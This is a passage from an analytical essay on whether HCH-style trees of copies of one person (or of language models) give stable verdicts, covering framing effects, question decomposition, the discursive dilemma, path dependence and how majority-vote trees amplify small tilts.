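Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and "different ways of describing the case". These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but had no time limit after that. The others received no such instructions.

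The effects remained large. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case like Push, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Only 24% rated Push and Switch as morally equal when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. In disaster problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% chose it when the options mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

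Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably reduced the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases as equal rose from 26% to 56% when the order changed. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

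The results also count against Mandel's explanation. Experts on framing should know that "200" means exactly 200 in these problems. When a participant was given a second disaster problem, with the opposite wording, the usual preference was weaker, although the words meant the same as before.

How relevant this is to HCH depends on what counts as reflection. In the disaster problems, the median time for the first answer was 77 seconds with the instruction to reflect and 45 seconds without it. Half a minute of extra thought is far less than an hour per copy, let alone a few days. Participants also didn't have to write down their reasons or show them to anyone who might object. The result for people with stable opinions is more troubling for the defender, because many of these people had presumably thought about trolley problems for years. But they were the ones who judged their opinions stable,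 and someone can feel settled about a case without having checked whether a different order would change their mind.

In the later experiment, the order of the cases affected the philosophers' principles less than their judgments about the cases. It made little difference to how many endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% against 62%), so the large shift from 2012 did not recur. A copy of Hugh asked for a general principle may therefore be less easily swayed than one asked about a case, but the evidence is mixed.

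### How large the effect is on average

Wording affects moral judgements beyond epidemic problems, though trolley and epidemic problems might be unusually sensitive to it. McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles, with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants, on moral judgements about options described by their good or bad outcomes. In experiments that showed the two descriptions to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It was slightly smaller for problems unlike Tversky and Kahneman's original (0.46, against 0.55 for similar problems), and about the same for students and non-students.

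Published studies probably overstate the effect, because small studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. McDonald and colleagues estimated that 93 results were missing, added hypothetical ones in their place, and got an effect of 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). On a standard conversion for yes-or-no answers, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to a shift from about 39% "yes" to 61%, and 0.22 to a shift from about 45% to 55%. The smaller shift would rarely change the answer of someone with a clear opinion, but it could decide a close question.

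Demaree-Cotton thinks that effects of this kind are too weak to make moral intuitions generally unreliable. She is responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later co-wrote the meta-analysis. He had argued that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. She replies that a critic must show it is sufficiently likely that the same person would have judged differently if only the frame had changed, not just that framing has an effect.

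Demaree-Cotton estimates that likelihood from the difference between groups. In one experiment, participants read about a man who lies about a defect to sell his car. Depending on the order of the stories, 88% or 66% thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger. She infers that 22% of judgements depended on the order and 78% did not. Across the studies she surveyed, an average of about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. She thinks 80% reliability may be good enough for initial trust. She expects everyday questions to do better, because framing effects tend to be weaker when people have strong opinions or a personal stake.

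McDonald and colleagues object to the calculation because the difference between two groups shows only the net movement, and some people may change their minds in the opposite direction. In the car example, the figures of 88% and 66% are consistent with anything from 22% to 46% of people changing their judgement. At the upper limit, 34% would move one way and 12% the other. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore closer to a ceiling on reliability than to an estimate of it.

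She also considers two objections that matter especially for Hugh. The first is that people meet many frames at once outside the laboratory. If five frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, only about a third of judgements would escape all five. Nobody had studied how such frames combine. The second is that an average of 20% could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. The difference may not matter in a survey of a population, but it matters in HCH, where everyone in the tree is a copy of Hugh. If he is one of the people who are always swayed, every copy he consults will be too.

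Measuring whether wording changes a person's answer requires giving the same person both wordings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue this in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and they test four kinds of moral framing effect that way. For Hugh, the best evidence would be his own answers to questions that differ only in wording, asked far enough apart that he forgets what he said.

His intense personal stake in the career question should reduce framing effects. But the question is also a close dilemma, so a small push is enough to change the answer.

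### Language models as copies

A language model is much easier to test than a person because it can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering earlier attempts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The tasks were 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

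The models favoured inaction more than people did, and they tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might therefore answer "no" when asked whether to take an action, and "no" again when asked whether to refrain from it. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas for a second experiment with 474 people, and again when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. The human participants showed no comparable preference for "no".

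Newer models still have this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers. He independently varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. This separates the effects of bias toward a particular word, bias toward an answer position, and a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes.

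Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, although Huang could not decode all of its answers. It endorsed the same action about 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required "yes" instead of "no". Most of this difference came from the word "no" and the rest from the position of the answers. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased by the same measure, at −0.08, but the neutral labels showed a preference of 0.42 for affirming whatever the question proposed.

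More reasoning reduced bias in some models but not others. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 was sensitive to the words, positions and labels, but at maximum reasoning all of its biases were small. GPT-5.6-Luna preferred affirming at every reasoning setting and with every set of labels, and the size of this bias ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. Huang concludes that reasoning reshapes these biases but doesn't remove them.

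Wording a choice as lives saved or lives lost may be an easier case. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to that wording. This is encouraging for the defender, though a model may also recognise such a famous problem from its training data, and Hugh's question about his mother is not famous. The same paper tested six models that answer without extended reasoning. Each could open up to four of seven cards with further information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The extra information did little to reduce the effect of wording in these models. The gap between wordings fell within 10 percentage points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, was clearly larger in 10, and was inconclusive in the other 6.

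These experiments show that many copies of one model can share a bias, and that extra thought doesn't always remove it. Copies of Hugh could also share biases, since they have the same mind, but their biases may differ from the model's. Cheung and colleagues compared several versions of Llama 3.1 and found the preferences for inaction and for "no" in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychological experiments. A tree of chatbots may therefore have faults that come from chatbot training and that no human tree would have. For HCHᴾ, where an algorithm predicts what a human would say, something like Centaur is probably a better guide, because it was trained to match human responses rather than to please people.

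### Asking in many wordings

HCH can correct for wording in ways a solitary thinker can't. The simplest is for the root node to send differently worded versions of the career question to separate copies and combine their answers.

This works best for biases with a known opposite. Suppose a copy endorses giving up the career 70% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", and 40% of the time when it means answering "no". The 30-point difference measures the effect of the word, and the average of 55% gives an estimate with that effect removed. Random variation between paraphrases also averages out.

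Cancelling a bias exactly requires the wordings to pull equally hard. Huang models the probability of endorsing an option as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's underlying stance, m is the pull of the frame, and s measures how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. If two wordings have equal and opposite pulls, their average always falls on the same side of 50% as an unframed answer. Now let one pull be twice the other. With θ = −0.05, s = 0.2 and pulls of +0.4 and −0.2, an unframed Hugh says "yes" 44% of the time. The two wordings give 85% and 22%, which average 54%, so the majority has changed sides.

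Averaging over wordings does not remove a bias that they all share. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) separates the general instability of models from errors that a particular phrase pushes in one direction, and reports these directional errors even in simple numerical comparisons with a known answer. If Hugh dislikes change and all his wordings begin with "Should I change", adding more such paraphrases only increases the tree's confidence in a slanted answer. Averaging also requires someone to decide how much weight each wording gets.

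It matters that the copies answer separately. In the 2015 experiment, participants who saw one disaster problem and then another with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split on the second. Seeing both wordings thus weakened the effect of the second, but it also made the second answer depend on what came before, perhaps because people wanted to be consistent. Separate copies avoid this dependence, though whoever combines their answers still has to read them in some order and may give too much weight to the first.

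### Restating the question neutrally

A node could try to remove the slant instead of averaging over slanted wordings. For the epidemic, it could write that 200 people will live and 400 will die under the programme with the guaranteed outcome, and describe the gamble the same way. For Hugh, it could list the options (keep the job and pay for carers, go part-time, resign) and what is known about each.

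HCH can shield deliberation from a slanted question in a way that a single person who has already read it can't, because a copy at a lower level never has to see the original wording. One copy can restate the question, and another can answer the restatement without knowing how the question was first worded. If the root returns that answer unchanged, the original wording can affect it only through the restatement.

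Listing both the gains and the losses should remove most of the effect of mentioning only one of them. It doesn't remove order effects, because even a neutral list has a first item. It can also leave a slanted premise in place. For example, Hugh's restatement might ask a balanced question after a paragraph about his mother's fall. *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine open models with slanted questions, neutral questions that follow a slanted premise, and both together, and finds that good accuracy on each wording doesn't guarantee the same answers across wordings.

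The copy who writes the restatement has also read the original. If the original made him think about his career, he may list five consequences for his career and two for his mother, and think the list is fair. He may also remove too much. "Now that she needs me" is a loaded phrase, but her need is a reason to help her, so a restatement that leaves it out changes the question. A second copy could catch omissions by comparing the restatement with the original, but he would then be exposed to the original wording too.

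### Asking the tree which wording is right

Hugh could also ask HCH which wording is fairest before he asks what to do. This should remove faults that he would recognise if somebody pointed them out. "Should I abandon my mother for my job?" assumes that hiring carers amounts to abandonment, and most copies would reject it. Once one copy had thought of part-time work, they would also reject a wording that left it out.

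The copies will find it harder to correct an influence that feels like a reason. A copy who has been thinking about his mother's need may sincerely judge that a fair question must mention it, while one who has been thinking about his career may find mentioning it manipulative. Knowing about framing effects gives little protection, since the philosophers who claimed expertise on them were just as susceptible. Any setting of HCH, including the wording of the question, can also lead the copies to endorse that same setting.

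A general principle for choosing the wording, such as "describe both options by what would be lost", might not settle the matter for Hugh, because the principles people endorse can depend on which examples they have just seen. In the 2015 experiment, some participants saw Push, while others saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Afterwards, 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them impersonally, against 22% of those who had seen Push. A tree that chooses its wording by principle will therefore still be influenced somewhat by whichever cases the copies considered first.

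The three remedies work better together. Separate copies could write wordings that favour each option, others could restate them neutrally, and the root could ask why any verdicts still differ. To survive all of this, an influence would have to affect the writers, the restaters and the root in the same direction. That is possible because the copies all share Hugh's temperament, but experiments would be needed to find out how often it happens.

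### An experiment that would test both predictions

The experiment needs pairs of wordings of the same question, several amounts of deliberation, and a measure of the gap between the verdicts. Language models are the practical choice for large trees, and the results would apply directly to trees of models. A smaller version with people, each answering one question as a fresh node, would show whether human trees behave similarly.

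Independent judges would first confirm that the wordings in each pair meant to be equivalent ask the same question. Other pairs should deliberately differ in content, such as "What do I value?" and "What should be done?" If a large tree gives the same answer to both questions in one of these pairs, it is probably ignoring the difference in content rather than correcting for wording.

The researchers would then run each wording with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies. They would vary the time per copy separately, since long thought by one copy and discussion among many might have different effects. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) isolates the effect of reasoning in a single model by keeping the weights the same and changing only the reasoning setting, using 100 scenarios that include paraphrased pairs. The tree experiment would need the same control. It should also compare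 a plain tree with trees that use each remedy.

Let A(b) and B(b) be the shares of "yes" for the two wordings with deliberation budget b. The gap is

G(b) = A(b) − B(b).

The measured gap between wordings should keep its sign, because chance alone makes its absolute size look larger than zero. Detecting a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10 with 80% probability takes roughly 800 runs of each wording at each budget. Across the four tree sizes, this requires about 1.8 million answers for a single dilemma, somewhat more than Huang collected in his whole study. A version with human participants would have to use much smaller trees.

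The gap between wordings can also shrink while a tree stays almost as sensitive to them. Suppose a small tree says "yes" 90% of the time with one wording and 60% with the other, while a large tree says it 99% and 95% of the time. The gap falls from 30 points to 4, but the difference in log-odds only falls from 1.79 to 1.65. The large tree is more confident about this question, but wording could still reverse its answer to a closer one. The card experiment with six models may have a similar problem, because most of the extra facts counted against the gamble and could push the answers under both wordings towards the safe option. Researchers should therefore include many close dilemmas and estimate the pull m separately, as Huang does. They should also include questions with known answers, to distinguish a tree that corrects its errors from one that makes the same error under every wording.

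The pull of the wording should approach zero as the budget grows if the defender is right, at least in trees that use the remedies, and level off above zero if the critic is right. A gap that started at 20 points and halved with every tenfold increase in copies would be 2.5 points at a thousand copies and about 0.04 points at a billion. Nobody could check the last figure directly, and a trend over three steps may not continue for another six. A gap that stayed at 12 points from ten copies to a thousand would be easier to interpret, because the defender would have to explain why much larger trees should reduce the gap when these had not.

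## Does the way a question is divided change the verdict?

Even when a question is worded fairly, the way the copy at the root divides it can reverse the verdict. Suppose Hugh should give up his career if and only if his promise binds him to do the caring himself (A) and his mother would be much better off with him than with paid carers (B). In each run, a copy accepts A with probability 0.7 and, independently, B with probability 0.7. A copy who receives the whole question approves the plan only if he accepts both, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs. If the root puts the whole question to many copies and follows the majority, it rejects the plan. If it instead puts A to many copies and B to many others, about 70% accept each, and the root concludes that the plan is right.

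With one copy on A and one on B, the chance of approval would still be 49%, so the reversal comes from voting on the parts before combining them. With 101 copies on each part, the root approves the plan more than 99.9% of the time. The undivided vote is less decisive because 49% is close to half. If 101 copies each answer the whole question, a majority still approves the plan about 42% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes around ten thousand copies.

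Dividing a question into more parts widens the range of probabilities over which the verdict can reverse. If a plan has k independent requirements and copies accept each with probability p, the two methods disagree whenever p is above 1/2 but pᵏ is below it. That range is 50% to 71% for two requirements and 50% to 93% for ten, so even fairly confident copies can be affected.

Which method is better depends on why the copies vary. There is presumably a fact about whether Hugh's mother would be better off with him. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of getting such facts wrong, voting on each part separately recovers them, while the undivided vote tends to reject the plan even when both requirements hold. But Hugh may have no settled view of what the promise binds him to. In that case, 30% isn't an error rate, and neither method is clearly more faithful to him.

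### The discursive dilemma

Scholars of law and economics noticed the same pattern in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. A majority supports each finding, yet only one of the three judges would hold the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002) call this a discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and give a starker example. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable.

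| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three employees reject the sacrifice, but a vote on the reasons supports it. Similarly, a tree in which copies of Hugh vote on subquestions could return a verdict that no copy would reach if he considered the whole matter himself.

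List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (he accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (he never accepts both) and deductively closed (he accepts whatever follows from what he accepts). The theorem is that no method of combining their judgments always gives a group view with these three properties while also meeting three conditions:

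- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of judgments that such people could hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on individual answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

To prove this for three people, suppose one accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both" then have two supporters each. By anonymity and systematicity, the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and closure then requires it to accept P, which it has just rejected.

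### When the order of decisions matters

A root that settles A and B before considering the plan may reach a different verdict from a root that starts with the plan. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (List, 2004) analyses such decisions on the assumption that earlier conclusions constrain later ones. A working paper of the same title (List, 2002) describes the procedure in detail. The decision-maker has an initial disposition on each proposition, the answer he would give if he considered it alone. He takes the propositions one at a time. If those he has already accepted imply an answer, he gives that answer, even against his disposition. Otherwise he follows his disposition.

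Suppose the root takes its dispositions from the votes of Hugh's copies, which favour A and B and go against the plan. Three orders give three outcomes:

- A, B, plan. The root accepts A and B, so it must approve the plan.
- Plan, A, B. The root rejects the plan and accepts A, so it must reject B and conclude that Hugh's mother would not be much better off with him.
- Plan, B, A. The root rejects the plan and accepts B, so it must conclude that the promise doesn't bind him to do the caring himself.

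The order therefore affects what Hugh concludes about his promise and his mother's welfare as well as what he does about his job.

It can affect a person who deliberates alone, too. List imagines a man who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime, and that if so, it is justifiable. He rejects national service if he begins with freedom and accepts it if he begins with crime, and every inference is valid in both cases.

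List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a proposition exactly when some of the initial dispositions imply the proposition and others imply its negation. If the dispositions are consistent, the order may still determine whether a question gets an answer at all, unless the person is disposed to accept everything that follows from his other dispositions. Order therefore doesn't affect the answers of a sufficiently rational individual, but it can affect a group's answers even when every member is perfectly rational, because no method that gives members equal weight can guarantee a complete set of decisions that is independent of order.

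Path dependence also gives power to whoever sets the order, and it can reward people for misreporting their views. If a copy asked about the promise can guess that a "yes" will end Hugh's career, and the copy opposes that, he has a reason to answer "no". Hiding the root question from the copy removes this incentive, but also removes context he may need.

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the model to framing effects by treating a choice as a sequence of background propositions and the proposition to be decided. List's proofs hold the initial dispositions fixed, but a copy's answer to one question might also change his disposition on the next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a way to measure this in language models. It uses six yes-or-no questions on each of 120 topics, paired in both orders to give 3,600 ordered pairs, such as "Is chess a sport?"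 followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" The researchers insert "yes" as the model's first answer in one conversation and "no" in an otherwise identical one, then compare the odds of a "yes" to the second question. Because they choose the first answer, the test separates the effect of having given that answer from any general leaning behind both answers. The same test would work on Hugh's questions about the promise and his career.

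### One man in every node

Copies of Hugh can face a discursive dilemma only if his answers vary, whereas a committee can face one because its members disagree, even if no member ever changes their answers. If every copy of Hugh accepted A and B and drew the obvious conclusion, the verdict would be the same whether the root asked about the parts or the whole. But his answers do vary with chance, mood and whatever else is in the message. With the probabilities above, three copies will reproduce the pattern of the three judges about 13% of the time.

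The result also depends on whether Hugh's answers to A and B vary together. Suppose fear is the only thing that moves him, and the 70% of copies who are frightened accept both A and B, while the calm ones reject both. Then 70% of copies also approve the plan, and there is no conflict. If 70% still accept each but the two groups overlap as little as possible, only 40% approve the plan. List and Pettit cite a theorem of List's that majority voting gives a complete, consistent and closed set of judgments if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. A single mood could line the copies up in this way, but several unrelated influences, such as a memory of his father and a bad day at work, probably wouldn't.

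The parent node also has more freedom than a voting rule. It can read the copies' reasons, send the question out again, or ignore a majority. But its choice of subquestions often determines what counts as a reason and what counts as a conclusion. List and Pettit describe this as giving some propositions priority, which restores consistency but sacrifices systematicity. They note that nothing marks propositions in advance as premises. Hugh might be surer that he shouldn't give up his career than he is of either A or B, and reason backward that one of them must be false, but he can't do this if the tree asks only about A and B.

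### Considerations that depend on one another

The example so far assumes that each part has its own answer. Some values are harder to divide because the importance of one consideration depends on the others. G. E. Moore called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

Suppose the root asks one copy how much it matters that Hugh's mother stays in her own home, and another how much it matters that Hugh is with her every day. The first copy imagines her at home alone and gives −2. The second imagines daily visits to a nursing home and gives +3. Together the reports add up to 1. But what she would love is to be at home with her son there, which Hugh would score at 8 if he considered the two together. Let h be 1 if she stays at home and s be 1 if he is with her daily, and let each be 0 otherwise. The value is

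V = −2h + 3s + 7hs.

Neither copy reported the 7, because it wasn't part of either question. If the best alternative scores 5, a root that adds up the reports wrongly chooses that alternative. Both copies answered their questions correctly, so asking more copies the same two questions wouldn't help.

A better division would ask about combinations of considerations. Ten yes-or-no considerations have 1,024 combinations and twenty have about a million, few enough for HCH to examine. But a copy who judges a combination of twenty considerations has to weigh all twenty together, which division was supposed to avoid. The task is easier if considerations interact only in pairs. Ten considerations have 45 pairs, so the root could calculate the value of every combination from ten separate scores and 45 adjustments. But someone must first establish that only pairs interact, which requires judging at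 least some larger combinations whole.

### One long thinker or a bureaucracy

Christiano has discussed with other alignment researchers whether HCH is like one person who thinks for a very long time. One participant gave the example of buying a house. With enough time, a buyer could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare their safety, price and so on. With many copies of himself, he could have each copy assess one feature of one neighbourhood, have others combine these assessments into a judgment of each neighbourhood, and then compare the neighbourhoods in a knockout contest. Another participant thought HCH was more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which each person thinks only briefly before passing a message on, however much thinking is done in total.

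Christiano replied that he did hope for something like a person thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether it will work out that way. He added that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way to define it. He also said we can't assume that a person who somehow lived that long would stay aligned.

In the house example, HCH and a long thinker might reach different answers. A garden may matter less near a park, and nightlife may matter more if the buyer can walk home, so the copies who judge whole neighbourhoods need more than a list of scores. If majorities among the copies form a cycle, the winning neighbourhood can also depend on the order in which neighbourhoods are paired. A long thinker would have another advantage, because after visiting thirty neighbourhoods he might realise that he cares about noise, which was never on his list, and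 start again. A node with an hour can revise its questions only a few times, and it learns about noise only if a copy chooses to mention it. Strong HCH reduces this loss by letting the node question the same copy further, but the node can't follow up everything.

For some purposes the resemblance needn't be close. One participant said that the safety case needs only a team of copies as capable as an expert. If a question has a right answer, a good team of copies and a good thinker working alone for a long time should both find it. But they could both do their work well and still disagree about whether Hugh should give up his career.

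### Ought's experiments on divided arguments

Ought built its first tools for dividing questions around 2018. By 2019 it was also testing whether people who each see only a small part of an argument can together judge whether the argument is sound. Ought's list of this work, *Factored Cognition*, includes the fullest of these tests, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

In that experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then wrote supporting subclaims and backed them with quotations, and another expert picked quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely the claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. The analysis covers 49 arguments (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones) and 2,722 judgments.

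Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Under the best settings, judges classified 69% of claims correctly with two levels of argument and 65% with one. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, so both figures are probably too high, and the data don't show whether accuracy differs between the two depths.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgments. A step passed if a chosen percentile of its judges' estimates was above a chosen threshold, and a claim passed if every step did. Using the lowest percentile with a threshold of 29% classified 67% of claims correctly, while using the median with a threshold of 75% classified 55% correctly. A setting between these classified 59% correctly, but the reported rates imply that it passed about 20 claims, while the others passed about 10 each. The same judgments therefore produced different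 verdicts. Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments harder to accept. If each of four steps passes 90% of the time, only 66% of the arguments pass. Finer division helped Hugh's plan under majority voting, but it would count against the plan under a strict enough version of this rule.

Some errors came from missing context. One was the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats" to comment on their maturity. One of the activists was a college graduate, but the evidence of their ages was spread across the review, so no short quotation could make it clear. Ought also describes a paragraph that leaves a reader with a good opinion of a film, although no single sentence conveys much. Ought's researchers expected larger trees to handle such cases.

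These judges were strangers who disagreed widely, so a tree made of copies of one man might give more consistent verdicts. But the experiment was easier than Hugh's problem in one respect, because the experts who had read the whole review could say which claims were true.

### Language models and divided questions

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,433 factual questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each question was asked in three ways. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it received a plan (list the founders, find their capitals, pick the northernmost) and worked through it in one response. In the third, which is close to weak HCH, it answered each step in a separate call, seeing only that step and any earlier answers inserted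 into it. The researchers checked every plan by hand to ensure that correct answers to all the steps would lead to the right final answer.

Dividing questions into steps helped weaker models most. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B got 32% correct when it answered directly and 61% when it answered step by step. GPT-5.1, one of three leading models of 2025 in the study, did worse step by step than directly on five of the six sets. On the hardest set, MuSiQue, it got 54% correct directly and 46% step by step.

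Changes in accuracy understate how many answers changed. On MuSiQue, the accuracy of the three leading models moved by at most 8 percentage points between methods, but their direct and divided answers agreed at most 59.7% of the time. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while many probably changed from one error to another. Some of GPT-5.1's changes may be due to chance, because the researchers couldn't turn off its random variation.

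Madhwal and colleagues compared only ways of carrying out one plan. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, define a test that compares finer and coarser divisions. Their example, "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", divides into when the war ended, who was President then, and who was married to that President. Merging neighbouring questions gives four versions, from three separate steps to the undivided question. A model is consistent if its answers agree across all four. The versions can disagree even when every step is answered correctly. If the first copy replies "1945", the next can truthfully name Franklin Roosevelt, who was President that year until he died in April, before the war ended. Merging the first two questions avoids this problem.

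Bottman and Richardson report that a companion study of twelve models and four sets of factual questions found a strong correlation between this consistency and accuracy. This consistency was also a better guide to accuracy than asking the same question repeatedly with some randomness. Hugh's tree of ten copies has nine links, and the root could merge or keep each one, so the tree has 512 versions. All of them share one outline, so none divides the question by year instead of by what Hugh would lose and owe.

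These studies can count disagreement as error because each question has a correct answer and the divisions preserve its meaning. Neither condition is assured for the career question. An experimenter could still find out how much the division matters, by running each division many times. If one division gives "yes" in a share p₁ of runs and another in a share p₂, a run of each will disagree more often than two runs of the same division do, on average, by exactly

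(p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose 70% of runs using one division reach a given verdict, and 30% of runs using the other do. Two runs using different divisions would disagree 58% of the time, but two runs using the same division would disagree 42% of the time, so only 16 points come from the change in division. This comparison measures how often the verdict changes without assuming that either verdict is correct. To measure lost accuracy as well, the experimenter would have to include questions with known answers that require similar weighing of several considerations.

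### Comparing several divisions

A defender of HCH can reply that a sensible root would try more than one division. It would have some copies answer the career question whole, others answer it through A and B, and others divide it by year or by the people affected. If all of them return "no", the verdict probably doesn't depend on which of these approaches is used.

The results with language models give this reply some support. Madhwal and colleagues had models say "I don't know" whenever the direct and divided answers conflicted, and this detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty. Their explanation is that knowledge tends to be stable while made-up answers vary. These error-detection tests are better evidence than another of their figures, which exaggerates the benefit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods agreed in some cases more than 50 times as often as they disagreed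 when the direct answer was correct. That ratio is large partly because the methods agree more often overall. If they agreed on 90% of questions for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the ratio would still be 9.

Agreement is less reassuring if the copies share a stable error. If Hugh has misremembered the promise for twenty years, for example, every way of dividing the question that relies on his memory will repeat the mistake.

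When different divisions give different verdicts, the root can at least find out why. In the original example, it would see 70% for A, 70% for B and 49% for the plan, and know that the copies aren't making a logical error. It could then ask the copies who accept only one requirement why they disagree. Perhaps some who reject A think that a promise to a dying man can't bind anyone for decades, and the others haven't considered this. If all the copies agree after reading that argument, the divisions will no longer conflict.

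If they don't, the root needs a rule, and the obvious rules give different results. It could let the majority of divisions decide, but the verdict would depend on which divisions it counts, much as a pooled figure depends on the choice of wordings. Or it could accept only what a large enough majority supports. List and Pettit report that such a rule never produces a contradiction among k propositions if the majority must be larger than (k − 1)/k. For A, B and the plan, that threshold is two thirds. A and B each pass with 70%, but the plan and its negation both fall short. The root can then leave the career question open, or it can also accept what follows from A and B and approve a plan that 51% of copies reject.

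## Do chance and starting conditions wash out or grow?

If enough reflection made conflicting verdicts agree, nobody would need rules for combining them. Christiano's early work relied on this hope. When another researcher proposed inferring people's values from their behaviour, Christiano replied that his own approach to indirect normativity was to let reflection continue until one could expect it to have "converged adequately". He added that this requires only the ability to predict what will happen as people reflect, not a theory of how a mind is built. For a committee, the reflection would include whatever its members do to reach a workable compromise.

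"Converged" can mean that verdicts agree across runs, across depths or across starting conditions. Hugh's tree might return the same verdict on every run, and keep returning it as he adds levels, but that verdict could still depend on whether the copies started calm or frightened. Christiano's hope also requires trees with different reasonable starting conditions to agree.

### A tree of majority votes

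A simple model illustrates how depth can remove chance without removing the influence of starting conditions, though real deliberation is more complicated. The copies at the bottom each answer "yes" independently with probability p. Every copy above them consults three copies from the level below and returns the majority answer. The probability of "yes" one level above the bottom is therefore 3p² − 2p³, as it was for the Hugh who asked the same question three times.

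Suppose an unaided Hugh says "yes" to giving up his career 55% of the time on the evening after his mother's fall and 45% of the time on the quiet Sunday. The probability of "yes" then changes as follows.

| Levels above the bottom | Evening | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | 74% | 26% |
| 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Anyone who ran only the evening tree would think Hugh had a settled view, since almost every run returns "yes" and extra levels change nothing. The Sunday tree would look just as settled on "no". The choice between Sunday and evening accounts for 1% of the variance in the answers at the bottom and more than 99% after eight levels.

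Let d be the tilt, the distance of p from one half. Substituting p = 1/2 + d into the formula gives a new tilt of

1.5d − 2d³.

A small tilt therefore grows by about half at each level. Even if the bottom copies say "yes" only 50.1% of the time, the top copy's probability of saying "yes" exceeds 99% after about eighteen levels. A tilt too small to detect by questioning a few hundred copies would decide the verdict.

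### What errors and checks do to the tilt

Now suppose that each copy above the bottom makes a mistake with probability e and returns the minority answer. If m = 3p² − 2p³ is the probability that the majority says "yes", he says "yes" with probability (1 − e)m + e(1 − m). The new tilt is

(1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³).

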